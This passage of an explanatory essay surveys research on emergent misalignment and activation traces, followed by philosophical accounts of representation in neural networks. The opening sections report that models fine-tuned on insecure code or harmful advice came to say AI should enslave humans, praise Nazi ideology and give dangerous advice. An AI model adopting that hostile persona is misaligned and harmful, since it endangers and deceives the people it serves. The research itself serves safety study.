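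It also became hostile in conversations unrelated to code. When asked open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. On selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers used GPT-4o to score each answer for harm and excluded incoherent answers.

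Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of comparison model. The first learned from secure code, the second learned to comply with harmful requests, and the third learned from the same insecure code, but in examples where the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. None became broadly misaligned in the same way. The third comparison is the most informative because only the apparent reason for writing the code had changed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the intent the responses seemed to show, as well as from their content.

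The effect isn't specific to code. Models also gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on lists of numbers written by a model with instructions to be evil. The lists often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the training data left out the instructions. Models trained on numbers from an ordinary or helpful version of GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers. The misaligned answers appeared mostly when the format of the question resembled the training data. Similarly, the models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to answer in a code format. The misalignment therefore spreads to new subjects but remains partly tied to the format of the training data.

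Safety training isn't necessary for the effect. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had only been trained to predict text, and it also gave many misaligned answers. They had to ask their questions inside a piece of code, because the model responded to everything with code. The code format made it harder to tell misaligned answers from insecure programs.

### Why the broad lesson may be easier to learn

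Turner, Soligo and colleagues made three more datasets in 2025, with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. According to Betley and colleagues, fine-tuning on these produced misalignment rates of up to 40%. Even a very small change to the model was enough. Such a change can take the form

new output of a layer = Wh + u(v·h)

where W is the layer's original weight matrix and h is its input. The second term measures how much of the direction v is present in the input and adds that much of the direction u to the output. It can only push the activity one way or the other along a single line.

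Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared becoming generally misaligned with becoming misaligned only in the training domain. According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the general change was much easier to achieve, as measured by efficiency and stability. This makes sense if a model already represents something like harmful intent. To give bad advice only about money, it would have to learn both to give bad advice and to check whether the question is about money. The check doesn't help during training, because all the training questions are about money.

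Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. No run was meaningfully less misaligned on other questions while fitting the training data equally well. They tried only one model and one dataset in this experiment, so a narrower solution may still exist. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's activity in similar directions for the training questions and unrelated ones, as one would expect if the model had learned a general change.

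Betley and colleagues review other research that found internal features that contribute to the effect. One feature, which the researchers interpreted as a "toxic persona", became stronger after training on insecure code and was then active on unrelated questions. Suppressing features like this one can substantially reduce misalignment, so the model probably uses them.

The explanation is still disputed, and the exact rates are uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that it can conflate misalignment with a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few good examples at first appeared to correct the models almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.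 These findings don't explain why the same insecure code had such different effects depending on what the user had asked for.

### Traces in unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's activity even on text that has nothing to do with the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned language models. Some had learned false facts, such as wrong instructions for baking cakes, and others had learned to give harmful advice, to love cats or to keep a word secret. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and calculated the average difference in activity,

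δ = average of (activity after fine-tuning − activity before)

for each of the first five words or word fragments.

Minder and colleagues then added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answered ordinary requests. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on risky financial advice recommended tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks. To test how informative the differences were, they gave them to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent could ask the models up to five questions, and it identified the general subject or aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the differences did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

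The shift seems to be a form of overfitting. All the examples in a narrow dataset have something in common, so a model can reduce its error by representing that thing whatever the input. Minder and colleagues tested this in three models by replacing each fine-tuned model's activity along δ with the original model's. All three then did worse on the fine-tuning data. Two did better on ordinary text, and the result for the third was unclear.

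A shift like this makes the model's behavior change broadly without making its representation broader. If fine-tuning adds the same δ to the activity for every input, the difference between any two inputs stays the same:

(h₁ + δ) − (h₂ + δ) = h₁ − h₂

A linear probe could recover exactly as much information from the new activity as from the old. In the three-property world, the equivalent would be a network that becomes more likely to answer "near" for every object but learns nothing new about color or shape. Emergent misalignment may be partly similar. A model that gives hostile answers about every subject has changed its behavior broadly, but it could be using knowledge of people and subjects it already had.

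Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of this kind after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. Mixing unrelated web text into a narrow dataset also greatly weakened the traces, even at one part web text to ten parts narrow data. However, the mixture also made one of the three models they tried this on noticeably worse at learning the intended false facts.

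## How the philosophical accounts apply to trained networks

Fine-tuning can change what a model does while leaving most of what it has learned in place, so tests of behavior and tests of encoding may give different results about how broad the model is. The philosophical accounts of animal perception can differ in the same way, because some classify a perceiver by what it registers and others by what it does with the information. The table applies each account's test to a finding about trained networks. The results are extrapolations, since the accounts were written for animals and people.

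| Account | Relevant finding | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Marr | After learning about new cities from angles, Park's seven-task network improved on every task; after learning about them from distances, it improved only on distances | The same network can look broad or narrow, depending on how it learns something new |
| Uexküll | Networks trained on ImageNet mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape | Narrow, because a change of shape often makes no difference to the answer |
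| Gibson | The experiments on navigators and game players didn't vary the agent's size or strength | No verdict |
| Millikan | The taxi network combines its position with whatever destination it receives | Broader than a signal with one fixed use, though giving routes is its only task |
| Neander | Networks trained only on distance also register what kind of object they are shown | Broad only if training gave them the function of responding to kinds of object |
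| Akins | MuZero's model predicts rewards well for actions the agent favors and badly for others | Narrow, because the model's accuracy follows the agent's own habits |
| Burge | Recognition networks can identify an object at many sizes and angles, but they also accept some images that look like noise | Constancy, but only for images like those in training |

### Functions that come from training

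Millikan's and Neander's accounts apply to a network only if its internal states have functions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training provides these functions. Much as natural selection keeps a signal that helps toads catch flies, training keeps a pattern of weights that reduces the network's error, and the pattern gets its function from reducing that error. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), philosophers of cognitive science largely agree that an internal state gets its content from a natural relation to something in the world and from a function that comes from selection or learning.

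Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives a detailed theory of this kind. It starts from a system's *task functions*, which are outcomes that the system produces reliably under varying conditions and that have a suitable history. The history is suitable if natural selection favored the outcome, the system learned it from feedback, it helped keep an organism alive, or someone designed the system to produce it. An internal state represents a condition in the world if the correlation between the two directly helps to explain how the system performs its task functions.

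Shea's example is a simple machine that moves along a line to a charging point. One internal register tracks the machine's position, another tracks its distance from the charger, and a third sets its wheel speed. If a faulty sensor makes the machine stop in the wrong place, we can explain the failure by saying the first register misrepresented the machine's position. Stopping there counts as a failure because reaching the charger has kept the machine running in the past. If an identical machine were assembled by chance, its states would represent nothing until it had recharged. Shea's theory therefore requires much less history than theories that rely on evolution alone.

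Shea mentions neural network training as a case in which useful correlations develop while the system learns how to behave. If his theory applies to these networks, one trained to estimate distance can represent distance, because feedback established its answers. The case is clearer for an agent that reaches the same place from many starting points than for a network that only outputs a number. The theory also seems to imply that an untrained network represents nothing, even if a probe can read color from it perfectly, because it has no history that would make its outputs successes or failures.

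Shea holds that the frog's signal represents flying food. The signal also correlates with small dark things, but that correlation helps to explain the frog's success only because small dark things are usually food. By the same reasoning, if a network uses rulers as a shortcut for detecting skin cancer, its ruler-detecting units would represent cancer, and they would misrepresent a harmless mole next to a ruler as cancer. But Shea also says that different stages of a computation usually have different contents. One stage might represent shape, another color, and a later one the kind of object. In that case, an early unit might represent the ruler and only a later one cancer. To decide between these readings, researchers would need to know how the network computes its answer, which a probe can't show.

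Shea also suggests a practical test for what a state represents. A state correlates with many things, and the best candidate is the one whose correlation with the state would help performance most if strengthened and harm it most if weakened. For example, the machine's position register might also correlate with the brightness of the light along the line, but strengthening that correlation would help the machine less than strengthening the correlation with position. The test can fail if a backup mechanism keeps performance up.

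*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) accepts that function-based theories can explain what the states of an organized system mean, but denies that they can explain how a system first comes to represent anything. It argues that saying part of the system has the right kind of use already assumes an organization that uses content. Networks start training with random weights, so this objection may apply to them too. If it does, these theories might explain what a trained network's states mean but not how they came to mean anything.

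### Properties that a network encodes but doesn't use

Suppose a network trained only on distance keeps a color signal that its last layer doesn't use. Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers talk about representation, and whether the signal represents color depends on the level. At the loosest, a state represents anything it carries information about, so the signal represents color. At the strictest, the information has to affect what the system does, either immediately or later through memory, so the signal doesn't represent color.

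At the intermediate level, the information must be useful for the system's goals or in a form that other parts of the system could easily use. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. The texture of the walls doesn't help the rat find the food, but would help if it wanted to climb out. Color is similarly useless to the distance network until someone gives it a task that involves color. Baker and colleagues don't consider any level more correct than the others, because each suits different research.

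Shea's theory is one of the stricter accounts. When honeybees dance to show where nectar is, the differences between dances correspond systematically to the differences between the directions they indicate. But a bee responds to one dance and doesn't compare it with others, so on Shea's view the relations between dances represent nothing. Rats, however, have brain cells that respond to particular places, and cells for neighboring places tend to become active together. Shea argues that rats use these links to choose short routes, so the links represent which places are close to each other.

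By this standard, a network represents distances between places only if it contains a map of those places and its later layers use the relations between points on the map. The taxi network probably meets this condition, because its map includes the streets between intersections and it uses the map to choose moves. There is no comparable evidence that Xie and colleagues' distance networks use the object categories they encode, or that chest X-ray models use race.

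The dispute is partly about words, since everyone can agree on which tests the color signal passes. But the definitions differ on what counts as an error. Suppose the signal indicates red when the object is blue, and nothing in the network depends on the signal. On Shea's theory, there is no failure for a misrepresentation to explain. If engineers later trained the network to report color, the same signal could acquire a function and then be right or wrong.

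### What the parts of a network stand for

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that the word "representation" has also misled people because it has two meanings. In neuroscience and AI research, it usually means an internal state that does some job, while in the philosophy of science it usually means something that stands for part of the world, as a scientific model does. Duede accepts that networks contain representations in the first sense, and that a whole network is a representation in the second sense because its inputs and outputs stand for things in the world. But he doubts that the parts in between stand for anything in particular.

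Scientific models vary in how many of their parts stand for something. In an ordinary regression equation, nearly every variable corresponds to something measurable. Physicists have also simulated flowing liquids on a grid of points that changes in discrete steps. The simulation can reproduce the overall flow, even though real liquids don't have the grid's structure. Duede sees no general reason to think that trained networks are more like the equation than the grid.

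One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts how much energy a material takes in or gives off as it forms. Researchers who studied it reported that its first layer grouped the chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers registered interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede accepts that each layer transforms information from the previous one, but argues that calling the results chemical concepts assumes what needs to be shown.

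Duede also rejects the argument that networks must build up concepts because their layers resemble those of the visual cortex. Far more signals in the cortex run backward than forward, and these networks have no equivalent. The idea that a network's representations are spread over all its units doesn't support that conclusion either, because if every unit helps to represent everything, there is no reason to expect an individual unit to have a meaning of its own.

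These are good objections to reading meanings into a plot of a network's activity, but they are less convincing against experiments that edit the activity. When researchers edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to match the edited board. This is close to the systematic assignment of meanings that Duede asks for, although the meanings belong to directions in the activity rather than to single units. Even in Othello-GPT, the answers to simple questions about the board predicted the activity well for fewer than half of the units in one layer. Duede's doubts are more convincing for photographs and X-rays, where researchers have no complete list of what a network could represent.

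### Abstraction and objects

A network that recognizes triangles has to group together figures that look very different, and philosophers have long argued about how people do this. In 1690, John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle can't be equilateral, scalene or any other particular sort, but must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this. He and David Hume thought people reason about triangles in general by letting particular triangles stand for the rest, but they couldn't explain how the mind finds suitable examples.

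*Empiricism without Magic* (Buckner, 2018) argues that convolutional networks show how the mind could do both. A cat seen from the front may look more like a dog seen from the front than like a cat seen from behind. Buckner calls the differences in size, position and angle behind this problem *nuisance variation*, and describes how networks gradually reduce its effects. Some units detect a feature, such as an edge, at a particular place. Others combine the results from neighboring places, so they still respond if the edge moves slightly. After many such steps, the network's activity for one cat is closer to its activity for other cats than to that for dogs.

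On this account, the general idea of a cat or a triangle is a region in the space of possible activity, so it doesn't have to be a mental picture with contradictory features. Reversing the steps could turn a point in the region back into a particular example, which Berkeley's and Hume's accounts require.

Buckner's account seems to fit the finding that recognition networks keep information about an object's position, size and pose, because each image can have its own place within the region for its category.

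Lopes (2023), in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, accepts that networks abstract in this way but concludes that they can't represent objects. The argument comes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another. To say what the two red shapes have in common, one has to identify the respect in which they are alike, which is that both are red. A system that has only similarities can define that respect only by its similarity to earlier similarities, which need defining in turn, and so on forever.

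Lopes concludes that networks represent only what is red-like or triangle-like, and uses W. V. Quine's term "half-entities" for such things. Even a network that recognizes photographs of the baseball player Derek Jeter may only group them as similar pictures, without representing that they show one individual. According to Lopes, representing an object or a kind as such requires a language of thought, with symbols for identity, negation and quantities such as "all". The similarities a network detects could trigger these symbols in a separate system.

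Buckner and Lopes disagree less than they seem to. Buckner tries to explain only an individual's own way of categorizing things, not concepts that require shared, objective standards of correctness. Lopes accepts that engineers who aren't trying to explain concepts can ignore the argument.

Husserl's regress also depends on the assumption that only similarity could determine what a network's states mean. Shea's theory suggests a reply, because feedback can make similarity in one respect matter more than similarity in another. If engineers train one network to report color and another to report shape, the two will group the same red triangle differently, and neither needs a prior definition of red. This reply doesn't explain how a network could represent individual objects. A network that labels single photographs never has to determine whether two of them show the same chair, so its training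 doesn't reward representing that.

Burge's standard for perception is much lower than Lopes's standard for representing objects, since an animal can meet Burge's without any symbols. Recognition networks come close to meeting Burge's standard for ordinary photographs. But they also classify some images of noise as dogs, which may be better evidence for Lopes's conclusion than the regress argument is.

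### The *Umwelt* of a network

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers et al., 2026) extends Uexküll's idea of the *Umwelt*, an animal's own world, to networks. An animal's *Umwelt* depends on its senses, body, surroundings and goals, while a network's depends on its architecture, training data and objective. A network trained to distinguish dog breeds and one trained to find tumors respond to different features, but neither has a better model of the world. Uexküll inferred the tick's *Umwelt* from its behavior, whereas Bosch and colleagues are interested in internal representations. A network trained to estimate distance that encoded object categories without using them would seem to have a larger *Umwelt* by their standard than by Uexküll's.

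Bosch and colleagues propose their hypothesis as an alternative to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which suggests that all sufficiently capable systems converge on one representation of reality. If there were a single best representation, the differences between systems should mostly be errors. Bosch and colleagues argue that systems come to resemble each other where they face the same constraints, and that many of their differences are useful adaptations. For example, bees can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but can't see red, and mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, compared with three in humans. Experience matters too, since people who learn to read may develop a new brain region for it. Bosch and colleagues see image networks' reliance on texture as another systematic difference of this kind.

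They also think researchers have compared too narrow a range of systems. Image networks mostly learn from photographs people took of human surroundings, and often from categories people named, so their similarity to human brains may come from this shared *Umwelt*. To test this, researchers could train networks on very different data, such as smells or echoes, and see whether those networks still resemble human brains.

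The differences between species are strong evidence against the claim that every successful system converges, but weaker evidence against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which allows for exceptions among specialized systems. Bosch and colleagues doubt that a bee with more brain capacity and more data would develop human representations, though nobody can test this.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) object to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis for a different reason. They argue that similarity scores rest on correlations, which can't determine what a network represents. If a horse in poor light sets off the same signal as a dog, the signal correlates with both dogs and badly lit horses, so something other than correlation must make it represent dogs and make its response to the horse an error. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026),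 who showed that larger networks have more opportunities to resemble each other by accident. After correcting for this, they found that many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

The *Umwelt* hypothesis allows for so many constraints that one could explain almost any similarity or difference between two systems by finding a constraint they do or don't share. To be testable, it has to predict which constraints will matter most. Xie and colleagues' networks for distance and for category, for example, had different objectives but developed similar early and middle layers, which the hypothesis can explain because the networks had the same design and training images. These results suggest that, except near the output, the variety of the images may matter more than the objective.

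### Knowledge for a task and knowledge of the world

In 2024, the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul made a related distinction for large language models. They credit these models with *instrumental knowledge*, the ability to do certain things. People also have *worldly knowledge*, which Yildirim and Paul connect with structured internal models of what the world contains and how it works. They suggest that a language model may acquire some worldly knowledge by learning its tasks, and that how much it acquires would depend on a trade-off between the demands of those tasks and the resources a world model requires.

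Some experiments on small networks fit this idea. Vakalis's networks didn't learn a hidden coefficient that would barely have improved their predictions. Liu and colleagues' orbit networks encoded either forces or ellipses more accurately, depending on how many past positions they were given. But these experiments weren't designed to test Yildirim and Paul's proposal, which concerns much larger systems.

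### Maps and experience

Some researchers have linked internal models of space to consciousness. In 2016, the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued that insects have a basic form of subjective experience. They wrote that the vertebrate midbrain combines information about the animal's surroundings, its moving body and its needs into a single model of the animal in space, and that this is enough for basic experience. They argued that structures in the insect brain do the same. Brian Key and other critics denied that the midbrain is enough for experience even in vertebrates. The biologist Shelley Adamo questioned whether Barron and Klein had explained consciousness or merely redefined it.

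Even if Barron and Klein are right, encoding a map wouldn't be enough for experience. The taxi network has a map of Manhattan and uses it, but it has no body or needs that the map could be combined with. Wijmans and colleagues' blind navigators come closer, since they sense their own movements, remember collisions and head for a goal. A decoder can draw a floor plan from an agent's memory, so the memory contains information about the layout. But this doesn't show that the agent combines the layout, its own movements and its goal in a single model and uses that model to decide what to do.
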